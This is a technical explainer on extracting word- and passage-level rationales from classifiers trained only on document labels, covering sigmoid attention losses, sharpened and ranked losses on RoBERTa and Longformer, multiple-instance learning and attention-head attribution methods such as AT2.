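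On the other tasks, the attention scores were less useful as word labels. Their F1 on learner errors was 28.27%, and even the supervised tagger, which was trained on labelled words, reached only 34.76%. On negative tweets, the attention scores reached 19.23% against the tagger's 37.02%, and on positive tweets 30.45% against 42.24%.

Rei and Søgaard don't report a version with softmax weights or one without the extra losses, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the sigmoid from the effect of the losses. The follow-up paper, *Jointly Learning to Label Sentences and Tokens*, shows that adding the losses to an attention LSTM barely affected classification, changing sentence-level F1 by between −0.17 and +0.08 points on four tasks.

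### The same layer on RoBERTa

*Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers* (Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei, 2021) replaced the LSTM with RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook researchers pretrained for longer and on more text. Despite the better embeddings, MAP on uncertainty fell to 20.04, from the 87.86 that Rei and Søgaard had reported for the LSTM. The layer gave nearly every word a score of about 0.99.

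Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei attribute this to self-attention, which spreads information about a sentence over many tokens. If the vector at "infection" also encodes that the sentence is uncertain, training does little to make the classifier favor "may".

The extra losses don't prevent this either. Scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 for "May indicate viral infection" give a minimum loss and a maximum loss of 0.0001 each. Their sum, 0.0002, is a hundredth of the 0.02 for the more sensible scores in the earlier example. As long as one token, perhaps a full stop, scores near 0, a positive text can have high scores everywhere else without penalty.

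#### Sharpening the weights

Their remedy was to raise each score to a power β before dividing by the total:

> αᵢ = uᵢᵝ / (u₁ᵝ + u₂ᵝ + … + uₙᵝ)

Setting β = 1 gives the original layer. With β = 2, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01 before the division.

| Token | Score | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.494 |
| indicate | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.494 |
| viral | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
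| infection | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

The exponent makes little difference to the two relevant words in such a short sentence, but it matters more as sentences get longer. If two words in a 25-word sentence score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the two relevant words get 44% of the total weight at β = 1 and 88% at β = 2. Without sharpening, a program that marked only the words scoring above 0.5 would leave out words that carry 56% of the weight in the document vector.

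Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei tried values of β from 1 to 4 and chose 2. MAP on uncertainty rose from 20.04 to 91.18, higher than the LSTM's. Such a large increase suggests that RoBERTa's vectors already contained the information about individual words, but that the earlier training had not made the attention scores reflect it.

Applying the exponent to finished scores couldn't have achieved this, since squaring doesn't change the order of the words. It has to act during training. The simplified classifier that Snell and colleagues analysed helps to show how. With sigmoid scores and an exponent, the document loss pushes the raw score of token *k* in proportion to

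> β (1 − p) (1 − uₖ) αₖ (sₖ − z)

As before, p is the probability of the correct label, sₖ is the token's evidence and z is the weighted average of the evidence. The new factors are β and (1 − uₖ). When a token's score reaches 0.99, (1 − uₖ) is only 0.01, so the document loss can hardly change the score. This may be why high scores stayed high. An exponent of 2 doubles the gradient. It also gives small early differences between scores a larger effect on the document vector, so training is more likely to widen them. The calculation ignores how RoBERTa itself changes during fine-tuning, so it is at best a partial explanation.

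#### Comparison with other methods

Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei compared the sharpened layer with LIME, individual attention heads from the encoder, and Rei and Søgaard's LSTM. They concluded that the layer significantly outperformed the existing methods across three datasets.

The exception was F1 on uncertainty, where the new layer scored 67.28 and the LSTM 72.42, although RoBERTa's MAP was high. A method can rank words well and still place too many above the cut-off. The results on learner errors show the same tendency to flag too many words. The layer found about 85% of the annotated errors, but only about 21% of the words it flagged were errors. These figures imply an F1 of about 34%, better than the 28.27% that Rei and Søgaard reported for the LSTM, but a learner using the system would see roughly four false alarms for every real mistake it flagged.

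A higher cut-off could reduce the false alarms, but choosing one reliably would require some marked words, and the 0.5 cut-off was meant to avoid needing them. LIME scores and the weights of an attention head have no natural boundary like 0.5, so both need a cut-off tuned on marked words before they can label anything. The two sigmoid methods do not need this tuning, which makes their F1 scores more impressive. MAP needs no cut-off, so it measures the word scores more fairly than F1 does.

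### Tasks with evidence on only one side

The maximum loss assumes that a negative text contains no evidence for the positive label. Uncertainty detection fits this assumption well, because a sentence with no expression of uncertainty is certain. Detecting learner errors also fits, because a sentence with no mistakes is correct. Toxic comment detection is similar, at least when the toxicity lies in particular words.

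The maximum loss doesn't suit film reviews, because both labels have evidence of their own. A negative review may contain praise for the acting as well as criticism of the plot. If the classifier is trained to detect positive reviews, the loss pushes the score of "superb acting" towards 0 in that review and towards 1 in a positive one. The network can satisfy both only by scoring the phrase according to the rest of the review, which is a different task from recognising praise.

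Tweets have the same problem. Rei and Søgaard give the example of a tweet that mocks the Dallas football team and is labeled "negative", but contains a phrase about the city hosting the Super Bowl that annotators marked as positive. They also had to split the data into two tasks, detecting positive tweets and detecting negative tweets, because their method handles only two labels.

Even with the task split, both the positive and the negative classifier gave a high score to the word "disappointing". This is the desired result for the negative classifier. But the word is also useful to the positive classifier, as evidence that the tweet is *not* positive, so a high score from that classifier doesn't guarantee that a word is positive. The document loss rewards attention to any informative word, whichever label it supports, and the maximum loss, multiplied by only 0.01, was apparently too weak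 to prevent this.

### Extensions to more labels and to phrases

Pîslar and Rei (2020), in *Seeing Both the Forest and the Trees*, extended the method to several labels by giving each label its own attention head. For a film review sentence, one head scores positive words, another negative words and a third neutral words. The model then applies a softmax across the three labels for each token, instead of across the tokens, so each token gets its own distribution over labels.

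They adapted the losses to match, so that at least one word should have the same label as the sentence and at least one should have the default label, such as "neutral". A negative sentence can now contain positive words, which makes the losses a better fit for sentiment.

Word labels learned from sentence labels beat random labels on only one of three datasets without the additional losses, and on all three with them. Pîslar and Rei made several additions at once, including a term that keeps the heads different from each other and an extra task of predicting neighbouring words, so the improvement can't be attributed to the adapted losses alone. Some of the gains were also small. When sorting learner errors into five types, the system scored 5.64 on F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, compared with 4.50 for random labels.

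Their appendix also describes how marked words can influence when training stops. Training usually stops when performance on a development set no longer improves, and sentence classification stops improving before word labeling does. Stopping based on word-level performance gave better word labels, but measuring that performance requires marked words. Pîslar and Rei estimate that the choice of stopping rule can make a difference of several percentage points.

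If some word labels are available, it can make sense to train on them. *Jointly Learning to Label Sentences and Tokens* trains the same sigmoid scores on sentence labels and on whatever word labels exist. With word labels for 20% of the training data and an additional language modelling task, its network performed about as well as an ordinary tagger trained with word labels for all of the data.

#### Predicting from the scores alone

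In Rei and Søgaard's design, the word labels and the document label can contradict each other. The classifier could label a sentence "uncertain" without marking any of its words. This can happen because the output layer receives only the pooled vector, and dividing the scores by their total removes the difference between high and low scores. If every word in a sentence scores 0.01, the output layer receives a plain average of the word vectors, the same as if every word scored 0.99.

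Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*, removed this possibility. Their task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, if the first sentence describes a man in a black wetsuit walking out of the water and the second is "a man in a wetsuit walks out of the water carrying a surfboard", the correct label is "neutral", because everything in the second sentence follows from the first except "carrying a surfboard".

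Their system splits the second sentence into short phrases and gives BERT the whole first sentence with one phrase at a time, masking the rest. It also tries longer phrases made by joining neighbouring ones. One attention layer scores each phrase for contradiction, and another scores it for neutrality. The prediction then follows from fixed rules:

- If any phrase scores above 0.5 for contradiction, the label is "contradiction".
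- If none does but at least one scores above 0.5 for neutrality, the label is "neutral".
- Otherwise the label is "implied".

Training uses the maximum loss but not the minimum loss, since every phrase in a sentence can be contradictory or neutral. The neutrality layer doesn't train on contradictory sentences, because their label doesn't show whether they also contain neutral phrases. The pooled vector is used only during training, and the final prediction depends only on the attention scores.

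The system classified 90.33% of the sentence pairs correctly, compared with 90.77% for an ordinary BERT classifier. Its phrase labels matched human explanations 84.75% of the time, although it had trained only on sentence labels. It tended to rely on the longer phrases, so Stacey and colleagues hid them in 10% of the training examples, which raised the agreement to 87.91%. Training on the human explanations raised it only slightly further, to 88.29%.

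Masking the other phrases also avoids the problem that Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei had with RoBERTa. The score for "a man" can't depend on the surfboard, because the surfboard is masked while BERT encodes that phrase. However, BERT has to process every phrase separately, and evidence spread over distant parts of a sentence is harder to find. Stacey and colleagues also acknowledge that how BERT scores each phrase remains as opaque as in any other neural network. The method shows with certainty which phrases produced the label, but a phrase may still get its score because of a superficial cue.

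#### Multiple-instance learning

The maximum loss makes the same assumption as multiple-instance learning, an older idea in machine learning. In multiple-instance learning, each label belongs to a "bag" of items, which here is a text made up of tokens. A bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive, and negative otherwise.

Recent detectors of false statements by language models use the same idea. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) scores each token of a model's answer from the model's internal vectors, but trains only on whether the whole answer is correct. Its loss uses the average score of the highest-scoring tokens, about a tenth of the answer, rather than only the highest score. Training raises this average for wrong answers and lowers it for correct ones. A second loss keeps the scores of neighbouring tokens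 similar. This approach spreads the training signal over more tokens than the maximum loss does. That matters for long texts, where *Finding the Needle in a Haystack* (Bujel, Caines and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the sharpened layer's scores drifted back towards 1.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) describes a detector that combines token features before scoring them, instead of scoring each token first. It computes many features for each token, keeps the highest value of each feature anywhere in the answer, and scores the resulting vector once. Taking the maximum preserves a feature that is active on only a few tokens, which averaging would dilute. The detector performed about as well as the full version of Niu and colleagues' system, which generates several answers to each question and compares them. It added a median of 0.5% to response time, while the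 full system took 7 to 34 times as long.

The drawback of this design for rationales is that the detector doesn't produce a single score for each token, because the highest value of one feature may come from a name and the highest value of another from a date. Sigmoid attention is somewhat less flexible, but it produces scores that a program can show directly to a reader.

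## Documents too long for a standard encoder

Long documents make it harder to learn word scores from document labels. The text may not fit into the encoder, and the model has to learn scores for hundreds of words, instead of a dozen or two, from one label.

### Length limits and sparse attention

BERT and RoBERTa take at most 512 tokens at a time. Longer inputs require much more computation because each self-attention head computes a weight for every pair of tokens. A text of 512 tokens needs about 262,000 weights per head, while one of 4,096 tokens, eight times as long, needs about 16.8 million, or 64 times as many.

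Developers often cut the text off at the limit, which loses any evidence after that point, or split it into pieces, as DeYoung and colleagues did. *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) described an encoder that takes up to 4,096 tokens at once. It uses sparse attention, which leaves out most pairs of tokens, so each token takes in information only from a window of tokens around it. With a window of 512, an attention head computes about 2.1 million weights for 4,096 tokens. Each additional layer lets information travel further.

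When Longformer classifies a text, the [CLS] token, unlike other tokens, attends to every token, and every token attends to it. This helps the classifier but could harm the rationales. [CLS] can gather the information that a review is negative in one layer and pass it to every position in the next. The vector at "popcorn" may then indicate the review's sentiment as strongly as the vector at "dull". RoBERTa had the same problem with single sentences, but a review has far more words whose vectors could encode its overall sentiment.

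### One label for hundreds of words

Bujel and colleagues put the sharpened sigmoid layer, which had worked well on sentences, on top of Longformer. After training on movie reviews, the layer gave most words a score close to 1.

Bujel and colleagues blamed the minimum and maximum losses, which act only on the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring token in each text. Each pass through the training data therefore gives two tokens per review a direct signal, so 20 passes could reach at most 40 tokens, or about 6% of an average 686-word review. They measured a share of 5%.

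The document loss reaches each token in proportion to that token's weight. If all words have similar scores, each has a weight of about 0.04 in a 25-word sentence and about 0.0015 in a 686-word review.

The problem is probably smaller than the 5% figure suggests, because the same parameters score every token, so a change for one token affects the others. Changing the losses is a better test of the explanation.

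### The ranked loss

Bujel and colleagues added a loss that covers every token. It sorts the tokens by their current scores and treats the top k% differently from the rest:

> Ranked loss = average of (score − y)² over the top k% + average of (score − 0)² over the rest

In a positive review of 700 tokens with k = 8, training pushes the top 56 scores towards 1 and the other 644 towards 0. In a negative review it pushes all 700 towards 0.

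The ranked loss penalizes scores that the minimum and maximum losses do not. For example, if one token in a positive review scores near 0 and all the others score 0.99, the ranked loss is about 0.98, because most of those high scores should be low.

The top tokens come from the layer's own ranking, which may be poor at first. If "the" ranks high, the loss raises its score further on positive reviews. But "the" is just as common in negative reviews, where the loss lowers its score. A word like "superb" is less common in negative reviews, so its score is more likely to stay high.

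The method still makes slight use of rationale labels, because Bujel and colleagues set k from the share of words that people had marked. This share was 8% for the movie reviews, and 9% and 13% for two collections of learner essays. A single number per dataset gives no information about which words matter, but it does give the model a rough target for how much to highlight. For the movie reviews, k would have been more than twice as high with the fuller markings that DeYoung and colleagues collected.

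### Encoding each sentence separately

The second proposal was to replace the long-text encoder with a compositional model, which runs RoBERTa on each sentence separately, joins the resulting token vectors into one sequence, and applies a single sigmoid attention layer to all of them. That layer, trained with the ranked loss, produces both the word scores and the document vector.

This model has no layer that carries information between sentences before pooling, unlike the ERASER baseline, which has an LSTM. A verdict in one sentence can't affect the word vectors in another, so the vector for "popcorn" in a neutral sentence stays neutral. But the vectors also lack useful context from other sentences. In "Friends told me it was a masterpiece. They were wrong.", RoBERTa encodes "masterpiece" without the sentence that contradicts it.

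#### Results on movie reviews

Bujel and colleagues tested the methods on the reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had marked up, 73% of which exceed 512 words. They defined two tasks, detecting positive reviews and detecting negative ones, with 1,200 reviews for training and 300 for testing. Only evidence for the label being detected counts as correct, so in the positive task any highlight in a negative review is an error, even if it falls on praise.

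The comparison included random scores and Longformer's own attention, taken from the weights that [CLS] assigns in the last layer. The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs. Word F1 and MAP measure how well the scores match human markings, and document F1 measures classification.

| Method | Positive: word F1 | MAP | Document F1 | Negative: word F1 | MAP | Document F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
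| Random scores | 5.46 | 8.46 | – | 6.02 | 9.90 | – |
| Longformer, sharpened attention | 6.89 | 7.81 | 93.41 | 8.34 | 10.59 | 93.52 |
| Longformer, own attention | 5.90 | 7.85 | 94.42 | 5.71 | 9.03 | 94.60 |
| Longformer, ranked loss | 14.13 | 11.97 | 92.63 | 19.62 | 16.44 | 93.92 |
| Compositional model | 25.46 | 26.82 | 91.85 | 27.27 | 29.78 | 90.82 |

Sharpened attention and Longformer's own attention found the marked words about as well as chance. Both classifiers still labelled well over 90% of reviews correctly, so a classifier can evidently learn its task without learning useful word scores.

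The ranked loss roughly doubled word F1, which supports the idea that too few tokens had been receiving a signal. But replacing Longformer with sentence-by-sentence RoBERTa, while keeping the ranked loss, improved MAP even more, so the encoder was a large part of the problem. Bujel and colleagues didn't try RoBERTa on longer pieces of text, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from processing sentences separately and how much from switching models.

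One negative review calls *Jack Frost* "dumb" and "corny". Sharpened attention gave both words a score of 0.99, along with almost everything around them. With the ranked loss, Longformer gave 0.95 to "corny" and 0.99 to a comma, but 0.00 to "dumb". The compositional model gave 0.99 to "corny" and to each word of "too muddled", but 0.01 to "dumb".

The ranked loss also seems to help a classifier ignore evidence for the other label, which Rei and Søgaard's classifiers had trouble doing. In the positive task here, sharpened attention gave the word "ludicrously" a score of 0.99 in a negative review, while both models with the ranked loss gave it 0.00.

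Even the best results leave many errors. In the positive task, the compositional model found 46% of the words that annotators marked, but only 18% of the words it highlighted were marked. Some of the false alarms may be real evidence that the annotators skipped. Others arise because information still spreads within a sentence. In one long sentence praising a Jet Li film, the model gave every token except one comma a score above 0.5.

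#### When highlighting everything scores well

Sharpened attention had a higher F1 than random scores in the positive task, 6.89 to 5.46, but only because it highlighted nearly every word. It found 92% of the words marked as evidence, but only 3.6% of the words it highlighted were correct. Random highlighting was correct 3.7% of the time, which is the share of evidence words in the test set.

A program that highlights every word has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of words marked as rationale, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). For p = 3.7%, its F1 is about 7%, which is higher than that of sharpened attention.

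The effect is stronger in the learner essays, where more words are marked as errors. Bujel and colleagues trained classifiers to separate beginners from advanced learners and checked the highlights against the marked errors. The essays came from the First Certificate in English exam and from Write & Improve, an online practice site. The table's row for highlighting every word follows from the formula and the precision of random highlighting.

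| Method | First Certificate: F1 | F0.5 | MAP | Write & Improve: F1 | F0.5 | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting every word | 26.1 | 18.1 | – | 22.2 | 15.1 | – |
| Random scores | 12.13 | 13.70 | 15.91 | 11.36 | 12.00 | 16.68 |
| Longformer, sharpened attention | 24.81 | 17.64 | 16.17 | 21.22 | 14.59 | 16.38 |
| Longformer, own attention | 14.23 | 15.57 | 14.67 | 14.75 | 14.99 | 13.76 |
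| Longformer, ranked loss | 22.23 | 23.40 | 18.82 | 19.11 | 19.65 | 18.55 |
| Compositional model | 21.08 | 23.19 | 19.67 | 20.44 | 20.22 | 19.44 |

Sharpened attention has the highest F1 of the trained methods on both collections, but highlighting every word scores higher still. The ranked loss and the compositional model are slightly ahead on F0.5, which favours precision, and on MAP. The best MAP is less than four points above random.

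Length explains some of the difference from the reviews. Only 16% of the First Certificate texts and 2% of the Write & Improve texts exceed 512 words, so encoding sentences separately helps less. The compositional model also tends to give high scores to the words near an error, which hurts its results more when the marked errors are short.

The labels are probably another cause. An essay's label gives the writer's level. Advanced learners make mistakes too, but the ranked loss pushes every score in an advanced essay towards 0, including the scores of real errors.

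#### Accuracy and training time

The compositional model classified documents less accurately than Longformer in all four tasks. Its document F1 was lower than that of sharpened attention by 1.6 points on positive reviews, 2.7 on negative reviews, and 8 on the First Certificate essays (81.32 versus 89.34), although the essay test set has only 66 documents. Judging a writer's level may depend more on how sentences fit together than judging a review does.

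However, the compositional model trained faster than Longformer with sharpened attention. A pass through the positive reviews took 436 seconds compared with Longformer's 603, and a pass through Write & Improve took 141 seconds compared with 357.

### Newer encoders and longer records

Newer encoders accept longer documents and can run faster. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, in which every third layer connects all tokens and the other layers use a 128-token window. *Clinical ModernBERT* (2025) describes a version for medical text and gives its limit as 8,192 tokens, twice Longformer's. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2026) reports that the smaller Longformer took about twice as long to run as a ModernBERT three times its size, so the compositional model's time savings might not hold against a newer encoder. These gains may not lead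 to better rationales, because ModernBERT still mixes information across the whole document, and a longer input leaves one label to supervise even more words.

#### Attention on hospital records

Results for attention on long texts are more favourable in medical coding, the task of assigning diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital records. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) used about 48,000 discharge summaries to train a classifier that has separate attention weights for each code. These weights reached a word F1 of 36.6% when training used only the codes, and 42.2% when training also used marked evidence.

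The gap is surprisingly small given the results on reviews, probably in part because the classifier had about 40 times as many training documents as Bujel and colleagues used for reviews. Medical evidence is also often a fixed term such as "hypertension", which is easier to learn than the many ways of praising a film.

The weights still tended to land on punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits. Setting the scores of these tokens to zero raised F1 from 36.5% to 40.2%. Edin and colleagues suggest that the encoder stores information about the context at these positions, and that the location varies between training runs because the loss doesn't penalise it. Multiplying each attention weight by a gradient score gave an F1 of 41.5% without training on marked evidence.

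These results also depend on a small amount of rationale information, because Edin and colleagues chose the cut-off using 60 summaries with marked evidence. Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *The Anatomy of Evidence*. They compared the method's best models trained with and without marked evidence, using the combined attention and gradient scores. The two models matched the human markings equally closely in 74% of cases, but the one trained on marked evidence had more exact matches.

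The choice of cut-off can change the result greatly. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) selected the 200 tokens with the highest attention in records averaging 1,691 tokens. For a classifier of the same family, these tokens had an F1 of 4.3% on exact word matches, compared with 30.1% for Gemini 2-Flash, a general language model prompted to find the evidence for each code.

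Annotators had marked only about 13 tokens per code in these records. If the selection was 200 tokens for each code, even a perfect ranking would have had an F1 of about 12%. Selecting 50 tokens, in tests limited to the 50 most common codes, raised the classifier's F1 to only 8.1% to 9.5%, so the cut-off doesn't fully explain the low scores.

#### Selecting passages instead of words

Another way to handle length is to highlight passages. *MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) applied multiple-instance learning to overlapping excerpts, mostly of 256 tokens. In the main version, RoBERTa encodes each excerpt separately, a linear layer scores it for every label, and the highest-scoring excerpt for a label determines that label's score.

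This design also saves memory. The compositional model has to keep intermediate results for every sentence until a training step ends, so GPU memory limits the length of the text. MIL-BERT first scores all excerpts without storing those results, then processes only the selected excerpts again to compute the gradients. Cadigan and colleagues trained it on texts of up to 882,343 tokens.

Its success at finding evidence was mixed. After training only on labels for whole stories, it judged individual passages for content such as violence or abduction with an average accuracy of 70.9%, compared with 74.7% for the language model Mixtral 8x7B. A second model classified the political bias of news sources with an F1 of 0.87, but scored only 0.39 on individual articles, not far above guessing among three labels.

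The selected excerpts fully determine the main version's prediction, a guarantee that attention weights don't provide. But 256 tokens is about a third of an average movie review, so a reader still has to find the relevant words. Cadigan and colleagues used gradients to find them.

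## Using the pretrained model's own attention heads

A fine-tuned BERT classifier computes attention weights in every layer, so a program can score words without adding a pooling layer or a new loss. The usual recipe starts from [CLS]:

1. Run the classifier on a text and save the attention weights of the last layer.
2. In each of that layer's 12 heads, take the weights that [CLS] assigns to the tokens.
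3. Average the 12 weights for each token.
4. Discard the scores of [CLS] and of [SEP], a token that BERT's tokenizer puts at the end of the text, then add up the scores of each word's subwords.

If aₕᵢ is the weight from [CLS] to token *i* in head *h*, the score is

> scoreᵢ = (a₁ᵢ + a₂ᵢ + … + a₁₂ᵢ) / 12

The last layer is an obvious choice because the output layer uses only its [CLS] vector. Of the attention weights computed in that layer, only those for [CLS] can therefore affect the prediction. FRESH, a method that trains a second classifier on the selected words alone, uses these [CLS] weights to select them.

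The scores take almost no computation, but they can be poor. Bujel and colleagues found that on long movie reviews, Longformer's [CLS] attention matched human markings about as well as chance.

### Choosing a layer and heads

The recipe involves several choices, and some ways of making them need rationale labels.

| Choice | Without marked words | With marked words |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Use the last one | Use the one that agrees best with the markings |
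| Heads | Average all of them | Use the best head, or the best few |
| Special tokens | Drop [CLS] and [SEP] | Same |
| Cut-off | Highlight a fixed share of the words | Tune it on the markings |

A method that reports its "best head" has therefore usually used some marked words to choose it, even if it was trained only on document labels. One of the 144 heads may also match a small set of markings by chance, so a fair test needs texts that weren't used to choose the head.

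Dropping the special tokens makes some heads count less than others in the average, because BERT's heads often put much of their weight on [SEP]. If one head gives [SEP] 0.90 and another gives it 0.10, the first has only 0.10 left for all other tokens and counts about a ninth as much as the second. Rescaling each head's remaining weights to sum to one would make the heads count equally, but it would also magnify small weights that may mean little.

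Averaging can also hide a useful head. Heads have separate parameters, so they can learn different attention patterns. One might attend to the previous token while another links a pronoun to its noun, and the training loss doesn't require any of them to attend to evidence. Suppose that in "The plot is dull" one head gives "dull" a weight of 0.60 and "plot" 0.10, while the other 11 heads each give "dull" 0.05 and "plot" 0.12. The averages are 0.10 for "dull" and 0.12 for "plot", so the program wrongly highlights "plot".

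### Attention in models that generate text

Models such as Meta's Llama generate text one token at a time. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a [CLS] token at the start could not attend to the text after it. In these models, the equivalent of [CLS] attention is the attention from each generated token to the prompt, the text that the user supplies.

To score a sentence of the prompt, a program adds up the weights on that sentence's tokens and averages the sum over the generated tokens. For head *h*, a piece of the prompt *s* and an answer of *m* tokens:

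> Aₕ(s) = (total weight from the answer's tokens to the tokens in s) / m

Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, has 1,024 attention heads, and they vary widely in usefulness. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes an example in which Phi-3.5-mini was given a report on an American football game and asked about Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. The model answered 21 yards and added that he had made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. As it generated those distances, one head in layer 19 put high weights on the same three numbers in the report. A head in layer 6 and another in layer 25 attended mostly to text that seemed unrelated.

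The useful heads aren't reliably in the last layer either. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) examined four models that process both images and text. Attention was no stronger on evidence than on other text in the lower half of the layers, but it was much stronger on evidence from the middle layers onwards. *QRAE* (2026) found small groups of heads that respond to evidence in several models built for web research. Their locations differed between models, and included layers 18 and 20 in one and layers 36 and 47 in another.

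A plain average over all layers and heads includes many weights that have little to do with the evidence. In earlier experiments by Cohen-Wang, this average worked well for some models and very badly for others. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that attention-based scores failed to single out the relevant tokens when the text contained distractors. Strong attention isn't a sure sign of importance either. In translation models, *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found a dissociation between average attention and performance.

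### AT2: one coefficient per head

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), learns how far to rely on each head. It gives head *h* a coefficient θₕ and scores a piece of the prompt with a weighted sum over all *n* heads:

> score(s) = θ₁A₁(s) + θ₂A₂(s) + … + θₙAₙ(s)

Training starts with all coefficients equal, which gives average attention. It then adjusts them until the scores predict what happens when parts of the prompt are missing.

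For each training example, the program removes a random half or so of the prompt's tokens and measures the probability *p* that the model would still generate the same sentence. It repeats this 32 times. "Removing" a token means blocking all attention to it, which leaves the other tokens in their positions. AT2's prediction for each removal is the sum of the scores of whatever remains, and the loss is

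> loss = −correlation(predictions, log(p / (1 − p)))

The correlation is Pearson's, computed over each example's 32 removals and then averaged over examples. The logarithm maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto an unbounded scale, which suits a weighted sum better.

In an invented example with two heads and a three-sentence prompt, head A gives the sentences weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and head B gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. Only the first sentence matters to the answer.

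| Sentences kept | Actual probability | Prediction, both heads averaged | Prediction, head A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The average gives the same prediction for the first two rows, although removing sentence 1 ruins the answer and removing sentence 3 has no effect. After the logarithm, its correlation with the actual results is 0.70. Head A alone reaches 0.99, so training would shift the coefficients towards head A.

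Doubling every coefficient wouldn't change the correlation. AT2's scores can therefore be used to compare parts of a prompt with each other, but a score of 0.4 doesn't correspond to any particular fall in probability.

#### What the training costs

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, which takes about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times. The coefficients then work for new prompts with no further removals.

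The method compared with AT2 is close to LIME and fits a separate linear model for every answer, using 32 to 256 removals each time. At 32 removals per answer, fitting separate models for about 2,000 answers takes as much computation as training AT2. A developer who wants to inspect a few dozen answers would do better with the separate models.

AT2 scores new answers quickly. Efficient software for running these models often doesn't store attention weights, so AT2 may have to recompute them from saved vectors. Even then, on Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 took less than half as long as one run of the model and less than an eighth as long as computing gradients.

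#### How well it predicted removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used four datasets to trace summaries and answers written by Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini back to the documents in the prompt. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it learned from the larger model's output. The distilled model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they used AT2 to trace the final answer back to parts of that reasoning. Each dataset supplied 400 examples.

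"Learning to Attribute with Attention" measured how far the probability of a generated sentence fell when its five highest-scoring sources were removed, and how well the scores predicted the effects of removing random sets of sources. AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients. It performed about as well as the separate linear models did when they were fitted using a substantial number of removals, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself.

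AT2 is trained on the same task this measure tests, predicting the effects of random removals, so the measure favours it over average attention and gradients, which are not trained on removals. Its match with the separate linear models is more impressive, because those are trained on removals for the same answer they explain.

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied nearly the same method to models that reason about images. They divided each image into regions and trained one coefficient per head on 2,000 examples, which took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. These are their results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, averaged over five task types. Prediction of removals is measured as a correlation, and the fall is the drop in the output's log-probability when the top five regions are removed.

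| Method | Prediction of removals | Fall without top five | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Learned head coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

AttnLRP passes the output's score backwards through the layers, and token activation maps use the model's intermediate vectors. Random scores reach 0.31, probably because removing more of an image tends to hurt the output, whichever regions are removed. Average attention does only slightly better. The learned coefficients use the same attention weights and match the best of the slower methods, so the weights contain the information but averaging obscures it. Kang and colleagues also tried replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network,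 which was no more accurate.

#### Pruning the prompt

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to improve answers. Each question in HotpotQA requires facts from two passages, which are mixed in with irrelevant ones. The model answered once from all the passages, AT2 scored each passage, and the model answered again from only the highest-scoring ones.

Over 4,000 questions, the second answers were better than the first. Pruning with AT2 also helped more than pruning with average attention or with separate linear models fitted to 32 removals. AT2's coefficients were trained on HotpotQA for this experiment, so general-purpose coefficients might give a smaller gain.

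#### What the coefficients learn from

AT2 is trained only on the model's own behaviour, without human rationales, so its scores are meant to be faithful, and any plausibility is a by-product. If a model relied on Spielberg's name, a well-trained AT2 should give the name a high score even if the answer was wrong, because training uses whatever the model generated. A high-scoring sentence influenced the answer but doesn't always support it.

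Cohen-Wang and colleagues note two limits of attention as a signal. A weighted sum can't represent interactions. For example, if two sentences each suffice for the answer, removing just one of them changes nothing. Attention also affects the model's probabilities for every possible next token, not only the one it generates. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to evidence for both, so the scores for "cat" will partly reflect evidence for "dog".

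### Selecting a few heads

Other methods keep a few heads and ignore the rest, which takes far fewer runs of the model. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) ranked heads by how much attention went from a question to the passages labelled as relevant, and about 70 labelled questions were enough. They kept 16 heads in the smaller models, or 1 to 2% of the total.

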